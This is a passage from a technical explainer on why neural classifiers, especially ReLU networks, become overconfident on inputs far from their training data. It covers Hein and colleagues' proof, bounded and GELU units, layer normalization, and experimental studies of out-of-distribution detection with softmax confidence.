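In a follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) proposed flagging any image whose top logit is far above the usual range for its class. They set the limit at the upper quartile plus a multiple of the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. With a multiple of four, the test flagged no genuine ImageNet images for ResNet-50. The test targets examples that an attacker has pushed far past the point where the class changes, and an attacker who stops at that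 point may well stay under the limit.

Pearce and colleagues had the same rounding problem when they ranked images by confidence, because images that all score exactly 1.00000 can't be put in order. Dividing the logits by ten before applying the softmax restores the order. This requires the original logits, because the order can't be recovered from the rounded probabilities.

### The premise, corrected

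In a softmax classifier, the log-odds between any two classes are a linear function of the final-layer features plus a constant, which is the premise Hess and colleagues needed. In many networks the log-odds are also piecewise linear in the input. *Mad Max* (2018) notes that this description is exact for networks made of piecewise affine parts, such as ReLU networks, but only a local approximation for networks with smooth units such as sigmoids.

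A softmax classifier's log-odds are linear in the features fed to its last layer, so they are unbounded. Features that keep growing in a fixed direction will in general drive the confidence towards 1, which supports part of the worry about extrapolation. But this linearity concerns only the last layer, and it doesn't imply that the features grow when an input moves away from the training data.

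## The proof that ReLU networks become certain far from the data

In a ReLU network, however, scaling up an input eventually widens the gaps between the logits. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. Their proof supplies the step that Gal and Ghahramani had assumed.

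A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof also covers leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of replacing them with zero. It also holds for networks with convolutional layers, pooling and skip connections, which carry values past a layer, so it applies to ResNets. Batch normalization does not affect the proof, because after training it only multiplies values by fixed numbers and adds fixed constants.

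### A network made of flat pieces

For any given input, each ReLU unit is either on, passing its sum along, or off, passing along zero. Suppose we change the input so slightly that no unit switches. Every unit that is on then acts as a plain weighted sum, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. For these inputs the whole network is therefore a single linear map plus a constant:

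$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here *f(x)* is the list of logits. The matrix *V* has one row for each class and one column for each input number, and *a* holds one constant for each class. In a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are $W_1$ and $W_2$ and whose constants are $b_1$ and $b_2$,

$$V = W_2\,\Sigma\,W_1, \qquad a = W_2\,\Sigma\,b_1 + b_2$$

where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Deeper networks have one such matrix for each hidden layer.

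All the inputs with the same on–off pattern form a region, and *V* and *a* are the same throughout it. Each unit adds one condition, that its sum is positive or that it isn't, and each condition keeps the region on one side of a flat surface. The regions are therefore convex polytopes, which means they have flat sides and contain the straight line between any two of their points. Some of them extend to infinity. A network with *N* hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it can be very large.

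### Why one class wins

As α grows from zero, the points α*x* trace a ray from the origin through the input *x*. Hein and colleagues prove in Lemma 3.1 that this ray eventually enters one region and never leaves it. There are only finitely many regions, so a ray that kept changing regions would have to return to one it had already left. That is impossible because each region is convex, so the part of the ray between the two visits would also lie in that region.

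Once the ray is in its last region, the logit of class *k* is $\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the *k*-th row of *V*. Each logit is now a straight-line function of α with slope $v_k\cdot x$. The class with the steepest slope overtakes all the others, however far behind it starts. If class *k* has the steepest slope, its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{\,\alpha\,(v_l-v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l-a_k}}$$

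Every product $(v_l-v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows and the probability tends to 1, which is the conclusion of Theorem 3.1.

The argument fails if two classes tie for the steepest slope. Two classes with identical rows in *V* have equal slopes for every *x*, so Hein and colleagues assume that *V* has no two identical rows in any region. If the rows differ, the slopes are equal only where $(v_l-v_k)\cdot x = 0$. These inputs form a flat surface with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper, so the theorem holds for "almost any" input.

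The proof uses no facts about training or the training data. A network with random weights would usually meet the condition too, so this kind of certainty doesn't have to be learned, although training that enlarges the logits can make it appear at a shorter distance along the ray. The paper's title can still refer to points "far away from the training data" because any finite training set is bounded, and the ray extends beyond it.

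### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x-2)$. The logit of class 1 is $h_1$, and the logit of class 2 is $2h_2$.

| *x* | Logit of class 1 | Logit of class 2 | Leading class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
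| 4 | 4 | 4 | tie | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 2 | 0.998 |
| 20 | 20 | 36 | 2 | 0.9999999 |

The input line has three regions, which meet at 0 and 2. To the right of 2, both units are on, the rows of *V* are 1 and 2, and the constants are 0 and −4. Class 2 has the steeper slope, and its lead over class 1 is *x* − 4. The lead is negative until *x* = 4, so the confidence falls to 0.5 there before climbing towards 1. Someone who had seen only inputs between 0 and 3 would have no reason to expect the network to end up certain of class 2.

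To the left of 0, both units are off. Both rows of *V* are zero and hence identical, so the theorem doesn't apply. The confidence is 0.5 at −10 and stays at 0.5 however far left the input moves. Identical rows don't guarantee low confidence, though. If the last layer added 3 to the logit of class 1, the confidence everywhere to the left of 0 would be 0.953.

Hein and colleagues consider their condition very weak. They find it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would violate it unless its output is constant anyway, and they say nobody knows how to make a network violate it on purpose during training. The small network violates it because both of its units switch on towards the right. Adding a third unit, $\max(0, -x)$, to the logit of class 1 would raise the confidence at −10 to 0.99995. A wide hidden layer has units that switch on in many different directions, so it is much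 harder to find a direction that turns all of them off. The proof also works under a weaker condition, that the steepest slope is unique in the region where the ray ends up, so two classes that never have the largest logit can have identical rows.

### How far is far enough?

The theorem guarantees that a large enough α exists but doesn't give its size. Consider a classifier with two inputs whose logits are simply the two inputs. Along the direction (1, 1), the classes tie at every α. Along (1, 1.001), the second logit is larger, but only by 0.001α, so the confidence is still 0.73 at α = 1,000 and reaches 0.99995 at α = 10,000. A much smaller α can be enough in real networks. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, the median α that produced 99.9% confidence in ordinarily trained networks ranged from 1.5 for a digit classifier to 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers.

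The theorem also does not imply that confidence rises steadily with distance. A ray may cross many regions before it reaches its last one, and in each of them a different class may have the highest score or the top scores may become equal. An input can therefore lie well outside the training data and still get modest confidence, as *x* = 4 does in the small network.

### Why temperature scaling and thresholds don't help

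Temperature scaling divides all the slopes by the same constant *T*, so the steepest slope remains the steepest and the confidence still tends to 1. With *T* = 10, the small network's confidence at *x* = 10 drops from 0.998 to 0.65, but it is back at 0.998 by *x* = 64. The same temperature lowers the confidence at *x* = 2 from 0.88 to 0.55, so the network is much less confident near the origin and still becomes certain at a greater distance.

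A confidence threshold fails because it rejects the wrong inputs. Suppose a person reviews every input that the small network classifies with a confidence below 0.8. The person would review *x* = 3 and *x* = 4 but not *x* = 10 or *x* = 1,000. With a threshold of 0.999, the person would also review *x* = 10 but still not *x* = 1,000, because the confidence exceeds any threshold below 1 if the input is far enough from the training data.

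Hein and colleagues conclude more broadly that techniques that work on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs. This is true of rules that treat higher confidence as safer, but a rule that flags unusually *large* gaps between the top two logits may be an exception. In their proof, this gap grows without limit along the ray, so such a rule would eventually catch every input to which the theorem applies. Ozbulak and colleagues' test for adversarial examples, which flags abnormally high logits, is a rule of this kind. Such rules would still miss inputs at intermediate distances. In the small network, for example, the gap is 2 at both *x* = 2 and *x* = 6.

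Hein and colleagues conclude that only a different architecture can remove the problem. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) therefore modify the architecture in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. The theorem also applies only to a single set of weights. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that averaging over many possible weights can keep the limiting confidence below 1 in two-class problems.

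### Scaling a single feature

Errors that multiply every input number by the same factor are less common than errors in a single number. For example, if a clinic enters a blood glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre into a system that expects millimoles per litre, the reading will be about 18 times too large, but the patient's age and blood pressure will still be correct.

Dennis Ulmer and Giovanni Cinà cover this case in *Know Your Limits*. Increasing one feature moves the input along a straight line parallel to that feature's axis. The line doesn't usually pass through the origin, but the convexity argument works for any straight line, so here too the input eventually stays in one region. There, the slope of each logit is the entry for that feature in the class's row of *V*. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the confidence in one class tends to 1 if *V* has no zero entries and the column for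 the growing feature has no repeated entries. A single faulty sensor or wrong unit of measurement can therefore make a network nearly certain, although the theorem doesn't establish whether a factor of 18 is large enough for a particular network.

Ulmer and Cinà also study three uncertainty scores computed from several networks, or from several runs of one network with MC dropout. Class variance measures how much the networks' probabilities for a class differ. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged probability is spread over the classes. Mutual information is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, so it is high when the networks make confident but conflicting predictions. They prove, without the assumption about duplicates, that all three scores approach fixed values as one feature grows, as softmax confidence does, so moving the input further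 away eventually has almost no effect on the reported uncertainty.

The fixed value can still be high. Suppose three networks are all certain about a distant input, but two predict class A and one predicts class B. The averaged probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the predictive entropy is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes, and it stays there at any greater distance. That would be higher than the entropy of most normal inputs, so a detector could flag the input. If all three networks predicted class A, the entropy would be close to 0 and the input would look like a normal one. The theorem therefore rules out uncertainty that keeps growing with distance, but it doesn't determine whether a group's entropy will be high enough to flag a distant input.

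Ulmer and Cinà's experiments fit this reading. They trained classifiers on the half-moons dataset, an artificial set of points in two interlocking crescents, and mapped each uncertainty score across the plane. A single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all showed large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less pronounced for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level of uncertainty depends on disagreement among the networks. For one classifier, they also checked their assumption about zero entries, and it failed at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in one corner region.

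### What training adds

Hein and colleagues' proof applies to any ReLU network, whatever its weights. In a 2021 paper, Keyulu Xu and co-authors proved that ReLU networks trained by gradient descent become linear along any direction from the origin. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that the two results agree but make different claims. Xu and co-authors' proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how extremely wide networks learn, whereas the argument from regions holds for networks of any size.

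Xu and co-authors also found that the network does extrapolate correctly when the function to be learned is linear and the training data are varied enough. The equivalent for a classifier would be a problem with linear true log-odds, like the two bell curves with a correct logit of 3*x*. A ReLU classifier that had learned this logit could rightly be nearly certain far from the data.

Rocha and colleagues extend the exception to functions with bends, such as |*x*|, provided that every bend lies within the training range. This condition matters in the small network, whose second unit switches on at *x* = 2. Training data between 0 and 1.9 would not reveal that bend, and another network without it could match the first perfectly on those data but become certain of class 1 instead of class 2.

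### Units that level off

The theorem depends on the hidden units growing without limit, which tanh units can't do because their outputs lie between −1 and 1. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that the output of a tanh network approaches a constant along any ray from the origin. The units in the first layer approach fixed values, so the units in every later layer do too. The softmax confidence therefore approaches a constant less than 1.

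The limit on confidence may be close to 1. If the gap between two logits is 3 tanh(*x*), the gap never exceeds 3, so the confidence never exceeds 0.953. If the multiplier is 14.4, the median gap that Ullah and Khojasteh measured on CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.9999994.

The levelling off can also begin well outside the training data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, to compute *x*² for inputs between −3 and 3. The target is 9 at both ends of this range, but the network's output kept rising beyond it and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. If these outputs were gaps between logits, the confidence would rise from 0.9999 at the edge of the data to 0.999999998 on the side that levels off near 20. Bounded units therefore prevent complete certainty, but they can still allow very high confidence that isn't justified.

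The softmax alone can't cause high confidence far from the data, because changing the hidden units removes the effect. Tanh networks use the same softmax as ReLU networks, yet their confidence doesn't tend to 1. Hein and colleagues prove a stronger result for RBF networks, whose units respond only near stored points. Far from those points, the probabilities of all the classes become nearly equal.

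### GELU networks behave like ReLU networks

Many transformers use a smooth alternative to ReLU called GELU. A GELU unit outputs $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The output is almost exactly $x$ for large positive inputs and almost exactly 0 for large negative ones. GELU networks aren't piecewise linear, so Hein and colleagues' proof doesn't cover them. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their own results extend to GELU networks.

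It would be easy to guess that a GELU network grows on one side of the data and flattens out on the other, as a single unit does. Rocha and colleagues measured what happens and found that such networks usually grow on both sides. The reason is that a network normally contains units facing both ways. The sum of two mirror-image units is

$$x\,\Phi(x) + (-x)\,\Phi(-x) = x\,\big(\Phi(x)-\Phi(-x)\big)$$

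which grows like |*x*| in both directions. They trained a network with 64 GELU units to compute *x*² between −3 and 3. Of its units, 34 faced right and 30 faced left, and far from the data the output followed straight lines with slopes of 5.50 and −5.93. At *x* = 200 the network returned about 1,100, where the correct answer is 40,000.

They repeated the experiment with networks of different widths, and the outputs of 14 of the 15 networks grew on both sides. In the exception, every unit was active only towards the right, so the output flattened out on the left. The confidence of the two-unit ReLU network stays at 0.5 for inputs below zero for the same reason.

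These networks predicted a number and had no softmax, so the measurements don't directly show that GELU classifiers become certain, but there is a good argument that they do. Ziyin and colleagues proved that ReLU networks approach a straight-line function along every ray, and they note that the same proof works for any continuous unit that behaves like ReLU at large positive and negative inputs, as GELU does. The logits of a plain feedforward GELU classifier therefore approach straight lines along every ray, and the class whose logit has the largest slope ends up with nearly all the probability, as in a ReLU network.

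### Layer normalization

Transformers also use layer normalization, which matters more here. It subtracts the mean of a layer's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then usually multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Doubling all the numbers before this step leaves the result practically unchanged, so the step removes information about their overall size.

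Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, give the resulting limit. If the normalized vector has *d* entries, its length is at most

$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{d} + \lVert\beta\rVert$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the size of the largest learned scale and $\beta$ is the vector of learned shifts. In a classifier whose last layer reads such a vector, this also limits the gap between any two logits. With 64 features, scales of 1 and no shifts, the length is at most 8. If two classes' weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can't exceed 8, apart from any constants in the last layer. With two classes, this caps the confidence at 0.9997, and if the weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, the cap is 0.9999999. Cross-entropy training tends to enlarge the last layer's weights, which raises the cap.

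Naim and colleagues show that normalizing only inside a transformer's blocks isn't enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, because skip connections can carry unnormalized values around each block. The standard designs avoid it because they also normalize just before the output.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) seem at first to contradict this in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, where they conclude that a single layer normalization anywhere in the network is enough. Their main theorem is about fully connected networks without skip connections, so every value passes through the normalization. They prove that when such a network is infinitely wide and trained with squared error, its output, averaged over random starting weights, stays below a limit set by the architecture and the training data. They also prove that without layer normalization, some training sets make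 this average grow without bound.

The limit depends on how the network is trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalization, no single limit holds for all the weight settings that fit the data equally well. Their guarantee therefore doesn't automatically apply to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because squared error has finite targets, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others.

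Their experiments used networks of ordinary size. On three simple curves, the predictions of ReLU networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of those with it soon levelled off. In a more realistic test, they trained networks to predict a structural measurement of proteins and tested them on proteins with a larger surface area than any in the training set. The networks with layer normalization explained about 50% of the variation in these larger proteins, against 31% for those without. The two kinds did almost equally well on proteins within the training range of sizes.

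A bounded output can still be wrong. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to continue polynomials, and beyond the training range the predictions stayed at fixed values regardless of the correct answer. When they trained a transformer without the final normalization, its predictions were no longer bounded, but the errors still grew sharply.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the case of images

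Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem requires an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Most images can't be scaled up far within this range. An image whose brightest pixel is 0.5 can only be doubled, and an image with even one white pixel can't be scaled up at all. Most handwritten digits contain a nearly white stroke, so they can barely be scaled up. The two most different images of 784 pixels, all black and all white, are only 28 units apart, so any ray leaves the set of valid images within that distance, and α can't grow without limit.

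Scaling can still help find images that a network is wrongly confident about. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the network was confident, then clipped the values back into the permitted range. Ordinary networks gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. This experiment tested only one kind of artificial image, and the theorem doesn't predict its result, because clipping takes the input off the ray.

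The theorem also gives no reason to expect a digit classifier to be confident about a shirt, since a shirt isn't a scaled-up digit. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports the opposite tendency. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often drifted towards a constant, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, this guess gives each class a probability of 0.1.

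The theorem matters most when a ReLU network classifies data without natural limits, such as laboratory values, sensor readings or sums of money, and nobody checks the range of its inputs.

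## How confident trained networks are on unfamiliar inputs

Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't predict how an image classifier will respond to a picture of normal brightness that shows something new, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Softmax confidence looked nearly useless in the earliest experiments. It looked much more useful in later ones, which used different inputs and a different measure.

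### Early experiments with noise

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed digit classifiers 10,000 images of noise, drawing each of the 784 pixels independently from a standard normal distribution. They counted any class probability above 0.5 as an error because the images contained no digits.

| Classifier | Errors on noise | Mean confidence on the errors |
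|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with a softmax | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each class | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest, so a maxout network is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 did about as badly, making errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with a mean confidence of 84.4% when it erred.

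With a separate output for each digit, the ten probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so the network can reject all ten digits at once. Replacing the softmax with such outputs removed about a third of the errors. The network still classified two thirds of the noise images as digits, so the softmax can't be the only cause of the errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this confidence to the linear parts of these networks. A linear model's predictions become more extreme as inputs move away from the training data, and inputs with larger norms get more confident predictions. This is essentially the extrapolation argument that Gal and Ghahramani later illustrated with a drawing. The RBF network avoids the problem because its units respond only to inputs near stored points.

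However, the noise was far from the training data in scale as well as content. The MNIST pixels in the paper lie between 0 and 1. Half of the values in standard normal noise are negative and another 16% are above 1, so about two thirds of the pixels in a noise image had values that no digit image can have. Treated as a vector, a noise image had a length of about 28, the same as a completely white image. Digit images have shorter vectors because they are mostly black. On CIFAR-10, normal pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, half that of the noise. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the false confidence caused by the size of the values from that caused by the absence of a digit.

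The errors were also concentrated in a few classes. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false digits as 5s and none as 8s. The CIFAR-10 network classified 49.7% of its errors as frogs and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Noise images apparently activate much the same features every time, so a test on 10,000 of them is less varied than one would expect from its size.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on this noise without losing any accuracy on digits. But they could still fool the network by slightly altering a noise image in the direction that raised a class's probability.

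Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used a more elaborate search for such images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). Their evolutionary algorithms produced pictures that a network classified with high confidence as objects people did not see in them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a long search was unnecessary, except perhaps for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a single step from random noise produced a fooling image of a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks.

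Fooling images show that networks can classify meaningless images with high confidence, and that such images are easy to find. They are weak evidence about how networks treat ordinary unfamiliar pictures, because they are found by searching for the inputs that get the most confidence.

### Above-chance ranking

In 2017, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel measured how well softmax confidence separated normal inputs from various out-of-distribution inputs that were not optimised to fool a network. According to a table compiled by Pearce and colleagues, the AUROC was 96% for CIFAR-10, 91% for MNIST and 90% for CIFAR-100. Outside vision, it was 94% for film reviews and 97% for recorded speech.

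These results don't contradict the noise experiments, because Goodfellow and colleagues measured the level of confidence, whereas AUROC depends only on its order.

Still, softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the usual criticisms of the softmax suggest. Pearce and colleagues also point out that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically raised the AUROC by only one to five percentage points. They try to explain why plain softmax confidence does so well even though cross-entropy training includes no unfamiliar inputs. One part of their explanation concerns the last layer, and the other concerns the layers before it.

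### Evenly spread classes

The last layer has a weight vector for each class. Pearce and colleagues found that training tends to make these vectors about equally long and to spread their directions almost evenly. In feature space, the training examples of each class cluster along that class's weight vector.

Evenly spread arrows cancel when added together, so the squared length of their sum is zero. For *K* arrows of length *c* with the same angle $\theta$ between every pair, this means

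$$0 = Kc^2 + K(K-1)\,c^2\cos\theta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \cos\theta = \frac{-1}{K-1}$$

The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Pearce and colleagues prove that this arrangement minimises cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, if the classes are equally common, their cluster centres are all the same distance from the origin, and there are enough features. Real networks came fairly close to it, though with many classes, the arrows of related ones, such as breeds of dog, were somewhat closer together.

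Even spacing matters because it makes confidence fall when the features turn away from their class's weight vector. With uneven spacing, confidence can rise instead. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which point up, left and right. Features of (1, 0) point the same way as the right-hand vector and get a confidence of 0.665. Turning them about 26 degrees downwards, to (0.9, −0.44), raises the confidence to 0.70, because they move away from the upward vector and no class's vector points down.

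Pearce and colleagues tested the effect on a small convolutional network that learned three of the MNIST digits. They froze the last layer's weights in various arrangements and trained everything else. Accuracy was around 99.5% in every case, but the network reliably separated digits from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, only if the last layer's weight vectors were evenly spread or were trained with the rest of the network. The arrangement of the last layer can therefore make a network worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs without noticeably changing its accuracy on familiar ones.

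### Weak responses to unfamiliar content

Evenly spaced arrows aren't enough to keep confidence low far from the data. The network that Pearce and colleagues trained on points in a plane also had well-spread arrows, yet its confidence rose there. The rest of their explanation concerns the features that reach the last layer.

A convolutional filter multiplies a small patch of its input by a pattern of weights, and its output is largest when the patch matches the pattern. Training shapes the later filters to detect what distinguishes the training classes, which for digits might be particular strokes and loops. A shirt contains few of these, and rarely in a combination that occurs in a digit, so its feature vector tends to be shorter than a digit's, to point between the class arrows, or both. Pearce and colleagues observed this in the small digit network and found a tendency toward it in larger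 ResNet-18 networks trained on several datasets.

They sum up the two parts in an approximate formula. With weight vectors of length 1, a feature vector *h*, and an angle $\theta$ between *h* and the nearest class arrow,

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\cos\theta+\frac{1}{K-1}\right)}}$$

For ten classes, the formula gives these values:

| Length of *h* | $\cos\theta$ | Confidence |
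|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.345 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.99996 |

If a typical digit has the values in the top row, halving either the length or the match with the class still leaves the confidence above 0.96, while halving both lowers it to 0.70. This may explain why softmax confidence can rank unfamiliar pictures well and still be too high on many of them. The mechanism fails in the bottom row, where a feature vector twice the normal length produces higher confidence than a typical digit even though it matches the class only half as well.

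Depth seems to strengthen the filtering. Pearce and colleagues trained networks with increasing numbers of convolutional layers on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other dataset as unfamiliar input. Accuracy soon levelled off, but the AUROC kept improving with depth.

They also tested more literally the idea that a network filters its input. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a convolutional network on them. They then gave it 2<sup>27</sup> random images, about 134 million, and looked at the five it classified most confidently as each digit. These images were noisy, but all had features resembling the digit.

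This is good evidence that the network is most confident about images with digit-like features. It is weaker evidence about typical noise, because Pearce and colleagues don't report how confident the network was about the other images. The sample also doesn't cover "the entire input space", although a caption suggests it does. There are 2<sup>81</sup> possible images, and random ones nearly always have about half their pixels white, so hardly any would look like a shirt or any other coherent object.

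### Where the remaining errors come from

Softmax confidence still falls well short of a perfect AUROC. To estimate why, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, each on one of five datasets, and tested each network on the other four. One of the datasets, SVHN, consists of photographed house numbers.

They compared the entropy of the softmax output, which did slightly better than the largest probability, with a density score. The density score is computed by fitting Gaussian clusters to the training examples' final-layer features, and it treats an input as unfamiliar if its features fall outside those clusters. If only the density score flags an unfamiliar picture, the picture's features were unusual but the softmax was confident anyway. If both scores miss it, its features presumably coincide with those of training examples.

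| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density score | Lost to extrapolation and overlapping classes | Lost to shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

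The published table and its caption each contain an error. The table lists the CIFAR-10 loss due to shared features as 0.7, but the density score of 89.3% implies a loss of 10.7, and only that figure gives the published mean of 7.4. The caption attributes the losses mainly to the rounding of probabilities to exactly 1, which caused no loss in these networks. The main cause is shared features, as the paper's text correctly states.

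In an example of shared features from the same paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots. It consistently classified MNIST digits as ankle boots with high confidence. The digits had landed in the same place as the boots in feature space, rather than beyond them as the 2016 drawing would suggest.

The results behind this average differ greatly between datasets. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation and overlapping classes together caused a larger loss than shared features did. When classes overlap, a network should be unsure about some familiar pictures, such as a garment that could be a shirt or a coat. If many familiar pictures get low confidence, an unfamiliar one has to get even lower confidence to stand out. The 4.2-point loss includes the effects of both overlapping classes and extrapolation, so extrapolation alone probably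 caused a smaller loss.

The split also depends on the density score, because any errors that remain after using it are attributed to shared features. A poor fit to the clusters would inflate that share. But Pearce and colleagues tuned the score to maximise AUROC on these tasks, which would attribute more of the loss to extrapolation. The exact ratio of 4.2 to 7.4 is therefore uncertain, but on the three datasets of colour photographs the shared-feature loss is roughly three to nine times as large as the extrapolation loss, and modest errors in the fit wouldn't reverse that.

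### Drifting towards a constant

Katie Kang and co-authors reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They measured how far a network's predictions were from the best possible guess made without seeing the input. Across eight datasets, that distance shrank as the test inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" traced how outputs drift towards a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, using rotated digits and noisy photographs in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Features of the altered images aligned less well with the directions that the next layer's weights amplify, so the signal shrank from layer to layer, especially in the later layers. The output then came mostly from the constants (biases) that each layer adds. In trained networks, these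 constants alone produced a prediction close to the best one possible without seeing the input.

Networks trained to predict a number together with its uncertainty predicted more uncertainty as the inputs became stranger. One of their outputs therefore grew, which suggests that outputs don't simply shrink towards zero, although that would also make a classifier less confident. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right CIFAR-10 class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average. As they added noise to the images, the predicted reward for naming each class moved towards −3.5 rather than zero, and the networks abstained more often.

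The theoretical part of the paper covers simplified ReLU networks and assumes inputs of limited length, so it doesn't conflict with Hein and colleagues' theorem. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. Even if an unfamiliar image produces outputs a hundredth of the normal size, multiplying its pixel values by a large enough number will make the network almost certain about it.

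Drifting towards the blind guess also does not always make a network less confident. For a classifier, the blind guess equals the class proportions in the training data. If 95% of a hospital's training scans were healthy, a network that had drifted all the way would classify any unfamiliar scan as healthy with 0.95 confidence.

Kang and colleagues tested mostly familiar classes in unusual forms, such as sketches of ImageNet objects or clip art of furniture. A sketch of a dog still has a correct label, so these results are less direct evidence about an input such as a shirt shown to a digit classifier, which has no correct label. In the Amazon reviews dataset, they kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. Misclassified inputs tend to get lower confidence anyway, so this probably made the drift look stronger.

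Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Adversarial versions of MNIST digits moved the predictions away from the blind guess and made the features larger at every layer. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the predictions toward the blind guess, as expected, but adding impulse noise made the features larger and the estimated ages higher. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise strongly resembled something the network had learned to detect, even though it was unfamiliar to a person.

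Feature length is also an unreliable sign of OOD inputs for another reason. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, argue that these inputs do not generally have shorter feature vectors, and that earlier reports of shorter vectors came mostly from simple, heavily trained networks. In SwinV2, a transformer for images, they found that lengths varied widely between ImageNet classes and even within a class, so a short vector could belong to an ordinary photograph. Pictures of a single colour did often produce short vectors, which fits the idea that a network responds weakly when there is little to detect.

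### Larger networks and harder pictures

Many classifiers now start from a network already trained on a large, general collection of images. Pearce and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on five specialised tasks, including satellite images, tissue samples and pet breeds. Softmax confidence separated each task's images from those of the other four with a mean AUROC of 99.0%. This is an easy test, though, because images from different tasks, such as tissue samples and pets, look very different.

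Researchers call unfamiliar pictures near-OOD if they resemble the training classes and far-OOD if they don't. Both terms describe the content of pictures whose pixel values are normal. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes softmax confidence as a baseline for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last column assumes a confidence threshold that 95% of images of the training classes pass.

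| Unfamiliar pictures | Type | AUROC | Share that passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| NINCO | near | 82.1% | 54.1% |
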